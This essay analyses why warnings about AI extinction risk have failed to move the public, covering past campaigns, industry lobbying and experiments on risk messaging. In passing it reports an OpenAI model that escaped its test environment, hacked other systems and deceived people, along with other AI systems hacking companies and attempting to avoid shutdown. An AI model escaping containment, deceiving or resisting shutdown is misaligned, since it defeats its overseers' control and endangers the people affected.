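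In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, argued that publicity had already contributed to inaccurate reporting, which could lead to premature regulation. AI researchers who opposed regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky also thought that government regulation at the time would probably be unhelpful or even harmful. A funder with that view would see public demand for action as a risk to avoid.

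Freitas-Groff (2017) reported in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* that most people working on AI safety then believed that only research was useful and that even outreach to elites should wait. They reasoned that nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI safe, so there was little to ask governments for, and that regulation might restrain careful developers and leave the field to careless ones. One of them compared the work to tackling climate change in 1900. Freitas-Groff accepted some of this reasoning but doubted that friendly public outreach would do harm.

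Effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of the field's money and staff, had a more general argument for avoiding the mass media. *The Fidelity Model of Spreading Ideas* compares publicity to the game of telephone, in which a message gets garbled as it is whispered from person to person. Its example is a long philosophical argument about choosing a well-paid career to give money away, which newspapers turned into "Join Wall Street. Save the world." People who first hear a garbled version may be harder to win over later, so wider publicity could reduce the number who ever agree. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* therefore favours personal contact and detailed research over mass media.

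Another fear was that warnings would speed up development. Karnofsky explains on his blog, Cold Takes, that people grasp more easily that AI could be powerful than that it could be dangerous. Someone who grasps only the first point may rush to help the right country or company build it first. According to Transformer, for example, Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

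This was a better argument against talking to technologists than against talking to the public, because an ordinary voter who misunderstood the warning could not have started an AI company. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever both attended the private conference in Puerto Rico and helped found OpenAI before the end of that year.

In late 2022, Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* collected the reasons people around her gave for not trying to slow AI down. Some feared losing an arms race, and others did not want to antagonise friends at AI companies. Some called persuading enough people absurdly ambitious, since even AI professors were nearly impossible to convince, let alone a large part of humanity. Grace pointed out that the same people were willing to try to design a godlike, perfectly good machine.

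The AI safety community said so little to the public partly because some of its members already believed, though they had barely tested the belief, that the public could not be persuaded. Poor communication and human psychology are therefore harder to separate as explanations than they look.

### The letter and the statement of 2023

The public campaigns began a few months after ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. It mentioned propaganda and the automation of jobs before it mentioned losing control of civilisation, so the community did not always lead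 with extinction.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement followed on 30 May. More than 350 people signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names among them the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no specific request. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), says that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was intended to overcome this. The statement was therefore meant at least partly to make the subject respectable among experts.

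The response surprised people who had expected ridicule. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI reported that the public and policymakers were more receptive than it had expected. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking attendees for their probability of a doomsday scenario. The community had been too pessimistic about at least part of the public, but MIRI could see only the reactions that reached it, and those are weak evidence of what the average citizen thought.

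The community was not ready for the attention. *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* asked why nobody had prepared tools and plans years earlier for convincing people outside the field. Howe writes in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that the media wanted more interviews in 2023 than MIRI could give. At the start of 2024, MIRI's communications team still had two people, one of whom had done most of the work alone since 2014.

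MIRI then hired three more people, but they struggled to explain technical ideas with upsetting implications to readers who knew little about AI. Senior staff knew the many ways clever people misread the argument, while some of the new writers had taught difficult subjects to mainstream audiences. Each group doubted that the other's approach would work. The team missed its launch dates for a new website, and some members were disappointed by how little they published that year.

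Wilson, who wants the community to build a mass movement, observed in a later forum post that extinction had mostly dropped out of major media coverage after the statement. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, journalists covered it mainly as a corporate drama. Concern in YouGov's polls fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024. Supporters of the Communication explanation would expect this decline if warnings need repeating. However, the poll series begins after the pause letter, so it can't show whether the letter had raised concern.

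### Books, films and petitions

In its 2024 strategy, MIRI aimed to persuade major powers to shut down the most advanced AI development worldwide. It planned to address policymakers, their advisers and the general public, and left protests and grass-roots organising to others. MIRI chose to be blunt in this new campaign, although several people advised more diplomacy. It replied that many staff at more cautious organisations agreed with it in private but gave a watered-down message in public.

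*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, came out in September 2025 and reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) says that interviews with the two received millions of views and that members of Congress called the book a valuable influence on their thinking. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million that year on all its work, including research. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach. Its year-end fundraiser brought in just over $1.8 million of a $6 million target.

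The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted over 50,000 signatories soon after the launch, and the total later reached 134,015. Daniel Roher's documentary, an official selection at Sundance and SXSW, follows him as he investigates AI risk while preparing for the birth of a child. MIRI staff gave interviews for the film but had no part in producing it, according to 4o4 AI's *MIRI Newsletter 125*. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme described in Transformer, trains people to explain AI safety on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

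| Campaign | What it asked for | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | A six-month pause by AI companies | 31,810 signatures |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Nothing specific | More than 350 signatories at launch |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | A worldwide halt to the race to superintelligence | Number seven on the bestseller list, millions of views of interviews |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | A conditional ban | 134,015 signatures |

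These figures are large for the AI safety community but small relative to the US population. If the interviews about the book had ten million views, each from a different American adult, they would have reached less than 4% of the country's roughly 270 million adults. The real share is probably lower, because some people watched several interviews and others live abroad. News coverage reached many more people, but often as a single story on a single day.

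### What critics say went wrong

The oldest complaint is that the arguments were abstract and full of jargon. Transformer cites a survey from about two years earlier that asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's mistakes. Their main complaints were "overly theoretical argumentation" and "being too insular". At the San Francisco protest in March 2026, one sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", which makes sense only to people who know that GPUs are the chips used to train AI.

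Jargon may explain why few outsiders paid attention before 2023, but it is a weak explanation for what followed, because the extinction statement and the title of MIRI's book are easy to understand.

Critics also blame the warnings' link with science fiction, and the community's opponents have used it. In July 2023, BCS, a British professional body for computing, circulated a letter against predictions of doom. Its head, Rashik Parmar, said the signatories believed AI "won't grow up like The Terminator" but would become a trusted co-pilot in work and health care, according to Fortune (2023). Yet only 2.9% of the people who rejected the extinction statement in Rethink Priorities' survey said the fear came from science fiction. Some may have found the idea silly and given a more respectable reason, but the link doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

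A more serious fault is the lack of a clear request to ordinary readers. The campaigns in the table asked companies and governments to act, and gave readers little to do beyond adding their names. One demand associated with the 2026 protests was for chief executives to commit to pausing if everyone else did, which a passer-by has no power to bring about. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that the task is less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them "that they can make a difference". The evidence on fear appeals supports this, since they worked about twice as well when they included a statement about efficacy.

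In 2024, MIRI asked its supporters to talk to friends and family and to vote with AI in mind, both of which anyone can do.

The AI safety community's narrow social base is easier to document than the effect of that narrowness. Transformer describes the San Francisco protesters as mostly men and nearly all white. It also cites a 2025 report by Seismic, which found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, although few women hold technical jobs in AI safety. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded the Frame Fellowship's parent organisation, says most people outside Silicon Valley and Washington respond to the community by asking "Who are you guys?"

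Even allies find some of the messengers odd. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* calls MIRI a loosely organised group of weird people, one of whom insists on wearing a sparkly top hat in public. When the reviewer was deciding on grants, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of groups with Harvard graduates or a celebrity scientist, and MIRI answered "moral clarity".

The warnings had a wide range of backers. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement, and people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and a retired three-star general endorsed MIRI's book. These endorsements seem to have helped less than they should have if unfamiliar messengers were the whole problem. But an endorsement on a book cover is much weaker than the same warning from a neighbour, a union or a church, and the community had few members who could deliver it that way.

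### Whether to join other people's campaigns

Many critics want the community to ally itself with people worried about jobs, children, surveillance or data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues in Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins constituencies with power of their own. McCoy says that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the groups that take part will shape the result. Transformer gives the example of an Ohio family in which the father is uneasy about new AI policies at work, a company is building a data centre behind the school, and nobody quite knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. Sherman wants campaigners to start with worries like these and use them to lead into the subject of extinction.

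Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement would never get around to addressing extinction. Leicht thinks the community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. A campaign that tries to address every complaint about AI, which Leicht calls an "omnicause", might win popular measures that do nothing about the gravest risk.

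Both sides can cite the November 2026 votes against data centres. The votes show that grievances about AI can win elections. But a local limit on buildings doesn't require a company to show that its systems can be shut down, so supporters could win every limit they asked for and barely reduce the danger of an AI system that can't be shut down.

The Future of Life Institute has tried to build a broader alliance. Its summary of the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 opposes replacing people and concentrating power, and refers to dignity, liberty and stronger communities, but does not mention extinction. This broader appeal might bring in people who would never sign a letter about superintelligence, or it might be the dilution that Leicht predicts.

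Transformer replies that the community has little to lose, since Seismic found that existential risk ranked last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group. I find this less reassuring than intended, because negotiators usually drop the demands of the partner whose issue matters least to everyone else. An alliance would probably help only if the community agreed in advance on a few measures its partners would also defend, such as independent safety tests.

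A mass movement also carries a risk of violence. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words. In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and the man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people a safer outlet, and points out that decades of climate activism have produced little violence against oil executives.

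Supporters of elite outreach can also point to policy. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that AI companies had sped up instead of pausing. But within a year of the 2023 letter, President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries had signed a declaration at a British summit on AI safety, and the European Parliament had passed the EU AI Act. The community can't take full credit for these. The European Commission, for example, had already proposed the AI Act in 2021.

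Such gains can also be easy to reverse. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A government loses little support by dropping a safety policy that few voters rank highly, so a strategy that relies on officials still needs voters to care about the issue to protect its gains.

### The industry's counter-campaign

AI companies and their investors have much more money to spend on politics. In August 2025, technology executives and investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* names the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the main backers and puts the planned spending at more than $100 million. The network's leaders had helped run Fairshake, a similar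 network that spent heavily to defeat politicians sceptical of cryptocurrency. Meta set up another committee in California and was expected to spend tens of millions of dollars on candidates who oppose AI regulation.

By spring 2026, Leading the Future had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. The lower figure is about 23 times what MIRI planned to spend on outreach that year. MIRI is only one organisation, so the comparison overstates the imbalance between the two sides, but the industry clearly has more money.

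This money can't explain why the public ranked AI so low before August 2025, because the committees did not exist yet. It also hasn't stopped people from worrying. Its most likely effect is on politicians, who may avoid the subject if they fear an expensive campaign against them. Voters would then hear less about AI at elections and have fewer chances to choose between candidates on the issue. That could keep AI a low priority for voters without changing how dangerous they think it is.

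The industry also sends mixed signals. Altman signed the statement that put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two years later, his OpenAI colleague Brockman was funding a campaign against AI regulation. A listener could reasonably conclude that the company did not mean the warning.

### What the record can show

The low salience of AI risk before 2023 is almost no evidence for the Human-limits explanation, because nobody had warned most people. The AI safety community spoke mainly to researchers and donors, discouraged publicity and had no plan for reaching anyone else.

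The period from 2023 to summer 2026 is more informative because the public saw campaigns that differed greatly in tone: a mild statement from eminent scientists, a blunt book from MIRI and a petition with a definite demand. In July 2026, ten months after the book came out, only 2% of Americans named technology or AI as the issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. One wrong choice of words is unlikely to explain that result across such different campaigns.

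The Communication explanation therefore has to rely on faults that the campaigns shared. They reached a small part of the population, usually only briefly. They gave ordinary people little to do, and they had few partners who could connect AI to the problems voters already rank first. All three faults are plausible, and the last two fit the steps at which most people drop out, which are ranking AI risk against other problems and acting on it.

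Too little exposure is the most convenient of the three for defenders of the explanation, because they can always say that the public needed to hear more. The claim can be tested only if they say how much exposure would be enough. The alarm of September 2026 comes closer to a fair test, because Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew far more attention than any petition had.

The community could have learned more from its campaigns if it had measured their effects. MIRI tried some rapid message testing in 2024, but in December 2025, after the book became a bestseller, MIRI was still looking for someone to find out which of its arguments worked.

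## Experiments that compare messages about AI risk

While MIRI did not yet know which of its arguments worked, campaigners elsewhere published a test of messages about AI in which extinction ranked last. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI and asked which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The test used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

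Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme across all demographic groups, but this slightly overstates the result. It was last or second to last in most groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

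This result fits both explanations for the public's inaction. If people respond to warnings about jobs but not to warnings about extinction, the AI safety community chose the wrong framing (the aspect of a problem that a message puts first). But supporters of the Human-limits explanation would also expect people to find warnings about their jobs more compelling than warnings about the end of humanity.

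### What last place means

Trippenbach and colleagues used a polling method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times they saw it. With 1,063 people answering 15 questions, each message would have appeared about 3,540 times. Suppose people picked a message about jobs as best 1,300 times and as worst 600 times. Its score would be (1,300 − 600) / 3,540, or about 0.20. A message about extinction with 600 best picks and 1,200 worst picks would score about −0.17. (The numbers of picks are invented.)

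The method stops people from calling every message compelling, as they can when they rate messages one at a time. But every question produces one best and one worst pick, so the scores average about zero, and some messages have to score below zero even if all 18 are persuasive.

The table shows two invented cases. In both, people always see the same four messages and correctly judge which would move them most and least. The middle columns give each message's effect on the share of people who contact a representative.

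| Message | Case A | Case B | Score in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +10 points | +2 points | 1 |
| Children | +9 points | +1 point | 0 |
| Weapons | +8 points | no change | 0 |
| Extinction | +7 points | −5 points | −1 |

A campaign about extinction would work almost as well as one about jobs in case A, but would drive people away in case B. The scores are identical in both cases, so MaxDiff can't distinguish a last-place message that persuades people from one that repels them. That requires a control group that sees no message, which this test did not have. Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public".

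They also did not check whether anyone signed anything or contacted anyone. They relied on people to judge what would move them, and people may be bad at this. In an informal 2024 poll, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, people estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or take away much of humanity's power, read an argument, and then estimated it again. One of the 11 arguments was a control that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. Some may have meant that it was a good argument about music.

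Each theme's score in the MaxDiff test also depends on just three messages. One message about mental health, in which an AI therapist made someone doubt what was real, scored so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which would otherwise have been zero. Another writer might have produced better messages about extinction or worse ones about jobs.

The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank called the Centre for Future Generations, and they set out to show how to mobilise the public. Their professional interest in campaigning doesn't make the ranking wrong, but a MaxDiff test always produces a top theme to campaign on, even if none of the messages would get people to act.

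### Why extinction might come last

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage poorly with dangers they can't connect to their own experience. The last reason draws on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves.

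The authors acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to messages about AI. Their own results count against the first mechanism, that reminders of death put people off. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet messages about them did better than messages about extinction. When focus groups discussed children, people repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots. If reminders of death put people off, the theme of children should also have done poorly. The theory behind this mechanism also has a poor replication record.

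The self-reference effect fits the ranking better, because most people have a job or know a child, while nobody has lived through an AI takeover. But the effect concerns memory, and people can remember a message without acting on it.

The paper also uses a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. When asked about AI's effects, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships.

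But Trippenbach and colleagues also report that around 60% of people in various polls, including this one, are concerned about losing control of AI, so people say they are about as worried about that as about jobs. The difference appears when they have to choose between the two, just as AI falls behind the cost of living when pollsters ask people to rank their problems.

### Comparisons with people who saw no message

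*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, as critics of the extinction statement had claimed. Unlike the MaxDiff test, the study had a control group. It consisted of three experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

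Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines with short opening texts about catastrophe, present harms or the benefits of AI. The control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups only in topic.

The headlines about catastrophe strengthened people's belief that AI could cause one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the increase was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, at most 7% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the increase was 0.31, but this was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

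The experiments showed no consistent sign that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Belief that AI could cause present harms rose by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though only the first increase remained significant after the correction. The second experiment came closest to supporting the critics. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance. In the third, larger experiment, such readers rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

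Participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, but the question covered only the next ten years, so someone who expects a catastrophe in 2045 would have given it a low score. More surprisingly, participants rated the impact of a catastrophe, if it happened, about the same as the impact of present harms. This looks like the numbing that Slovic describes, but a scale that stops at 10 could produce the same result, since someone who gives job losses a 9 has almost no room to rate extinction higher.

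In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes an experiment for a master's degree at Oxford that also surveyed 1,200 Americans about policy. Three groups read different versions of an article explaining that AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One version focused on the danger, another on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. A fourth group was the control.

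After reading the frightening article, 9% of people rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other two did.

These results make it unlikely that warnings of catastrophe generally repel people, even if other messages scored higher than them in a MaxDiff test. If such warnings made readers defensive, support for regulation should have fallen. The hopeful article produced the most support for regulation, though not by a statistically significant margin. Its readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work, which fits the evidence that fear appeals do better when they include a statement about efficacy. However, there was only one article of each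 kind, so something other than emotional tone may have made the difference. Johanna also admits to testing too many things without robust hypotheses.

### Wording, victims and dates

Changing a text's wording seems to affect readers' opinions less than changing its subject. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 people neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some read versions that described the software as thinking and making decisions, and others read the same facts without such language. The wording made little or no difference to how their opinions changed.

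Another 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether they worried more about humans losing control of AI.

For AI's effect on society, the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. That makes it almost certain that opinions changed, but it doesn't show by how much. The result on safety testing is less certain because people answered different questions before and after reading. If the later questions prompted more doubt, that alone would have lowered their confidence.

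Warnings about AI may work better when they tell the story of one person. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a harm such as deepfakes or biased facial recognition. Every story raised concern, but stories about a single victim raised it significantly more than stories that gave statistics. This is surprising because large replications of the original charity experiments found no such effect. The researchers attribute the difference to vividness, and the replications may have used less vivid stories.

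The most compelling story described the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only story not based on a news report, so a danger can evidently seem vivid before it has happened. But one person poisoned by a nerve agent is much easier to picture than the end of humanity.

Giving an earlier date for AI's arrival seems to do little to change people's views. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some Americans that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive in 2026, told others 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read a distant date. ScienceBlog, which puts the sample at 2,440 adults, reports that most did not change their minds about what the government should do either. This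 agrees with the failed replications of construal level theory. The experiment varied only the date, so it doesn't show that warnings about jobs are useless.

### Whether to lead with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with jobs and children, and to use the resulting public pressure to win laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This can work only if messages about jobs lead people to act, and it is not clear that they do.

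In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read a pessimistic, optimistic or balanced statement by a fictional politician about the economic effects of AI and automation, or no statement at all. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, raised this share by 6.7 percentage points.

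Participants could also choose a petition and sign it on Change.org. Reading the optimistic or the balanced statement lowered their willingness to sign by about three points, and the researchers conclude that turning AI into a political issue reduces mobilisation. People may not see losing a job as a political problem. In the focus groups held for Trippenbach and colleagues, people cared deeply about work but often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

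Some of the evidence about children comes from Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the pause letter and the extinction statement, then rose in August 2025 when the press reported Adam Raine's suicide. This doesn't show that a message about children would have the same effect as news of a real death.

Campaigns about jobs and children may succeed and still do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, as Leicht fears. They would help only if people who worry about these subjects also came to worry about catastrophe, or if laws passed for other reasons also covered it.

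*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* draws on Hoes and Gilardi to argue that people who worry about one danger from AI do not usually worry less about others. The experiments support that, but they don't show that one worry reliably increases another. The reported effects also come from reading about catastrophe, whereas a campaign about jobs needs worry about jobs to increase worry about catastrophe.

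Focus groups suggest that this doesn't happen by itself. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI. The firm planned to begin with present concerns and use the credibility this earned to introduce the topic of catastrophe. In the first round, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warning of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

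For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer found catastrophe implausible. The firm credits the incident, although it had also changed other parts of the script. It had no control group and does not state how many people took part.

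If the firm is right, a real incident made catastrophe believable when talk of present problems had not. This fits with the eight-week exercise, in which the sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their forecasts.

Campaigners may not need to make more people worry, though, if they can get the right laws passed. In its first round, Engagious found that people supported all six policies it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. An agency that learned to test chatbots for harm to children could later test more powerful systems for attempts to avoid shutdown.

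But legislators might just set a minimum age for using chatbots, which would not make any system easier to shut down. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that this could happen and that campaigners would have to push deliberately for broader rules. They compare the process to how air quality, biodiversity and energy security became a single environmental agenda, but don't offer the comparison as a prediction.

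Voters' support for a policy also depends on the alternatives. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, 57% preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no rules on AI. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to follow safety rules, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centre. The rules included protections against extreme risks, so a campaign that began with data centres could ask for measures relevant to extinction. However, the rules also included job protections such as retraining, and the poll can't show which protections voters were responding to.

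Researchers could test the spread of worry directly by randomly assigning people to see a message about jobs, one about extinction, both or neither. A month later, they could ask people how they rank AI against other problems and what they have done about it.

### How large the effects are and how long they last

A single short argument usually changes people's views very little. In the poll that included the argument about music, the other ten arguments raised people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe by about 1.3% on average. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate and 7 raised it.

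The argument from expert opinion did worst. One reader pointed out that this was probably because participants read that experts put the risk at around 5%. The participants' own average was 24%, so the experts' estimate gave many of them a reason to worry less.

An hour of argument moves people more, at least those who chose to hear it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. It fell by 4 points among the ten self-described experts, but only two of them changed their answer.

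Soares gave the talk, there was no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. The audience was also unusual, since 93% already agreed with the extinction statement before the event. Still, nobody in the group that knew a little lowered their estimate, which shows that a blunt warning need not put newcomers off.

Some of the largest reported effects come from asking people whether they have changed their minds. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of people said they had become moderately or much more concerned after reading a three-minute article about superintelligence. People who report such a change may be trying to please the researcher, so a comparison with a control group is more reliable.

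None of these results show whether a message changes how people rank AI against problems like the cost of living, the step most people don't get past. They also don't show how long any change lasts, because Hoes and Gilardi, Johanna, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all questioned people soon after they had read or heard the message.

People are also easier to persuade in surveys, because they have agreed to read a message they could ignore elsewhere. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which covert persuasion by a chatbot barely changed people's politics, and argues that survey experiments probably overstate how persuasive chatbots are in ordinary use. The experiment wasn't about AI risk, and a chatbot is different from a news story, but people can skip a news story about extinction at least as easily as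 they can avoid talking politics with a chatbot.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, was among the first to measure the effect of public warnings. In a discussion of *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, one of its members argued that campaigners should use surveys to find out how well earlier speakers had done. In a comment on the study by Johanna, the group put public awareness at 7% in early 2023 and 12% by the middle of that year. The pause letter and the extinction statement came out in those months, but there was also a lot of news about ChatGPT, and without a comparison group we can't attribute the rise to the warnings.

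The biggest drop-off is between intending to act and acting. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of participants said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% signed one. Hoes and Gilardi also measured petition signing, but their article gives no results for it.

Suppose a campaign about AI reaches a million people and raises the share who say they will sign a petition by three percentage points, or 30,000 people. If they follow through at the rate that Battiston and colleagues found, the campaign gains about 2,100 signatures, or one for every 480 people reached.

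## The warnings of September 2026 as a test of messenger and timing

In September 2026, a warning of extinction spread widely without any researcher asking people to read it. The episode is a rough natural experiment on messenger and timing, because the claim was years old but the public had not heard of the man making it, and AI systems had recently given people more reason to worry.

### The resignation and the response

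On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (PBS News Hour, 2026) quotes him as writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

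Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Better-known researchers followed, and Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% risk "a not unreasonable estimate". Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe, but now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of it very soon.

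The post had more than 70 million views by the following evening and soon passed 115 million, although one person can account for several views. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. The heads of the leading AI companies then called for a slowdown, which drew more attention, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

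### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. The table compares Coxon's post with four earlier warnings from the article.

| Warning | What it said or asked for | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, May 2023 | A 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe | Newspaper interview |
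| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in two days |
| More than 1,100 AI company staff sign a letter, July 2026 | Government support for tools to pace AI development | Open letter |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Over 100 million within days |

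Amrith Ramkumar, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who had interviewed Coxon, told PBS News Hour that the warning drew attention because Coxon was quitting the industry. Coxon had worked at two of its top companies and expected major risks as early as late 2027. He also spoke soon after several incidents in which AI systems hacked other companies.

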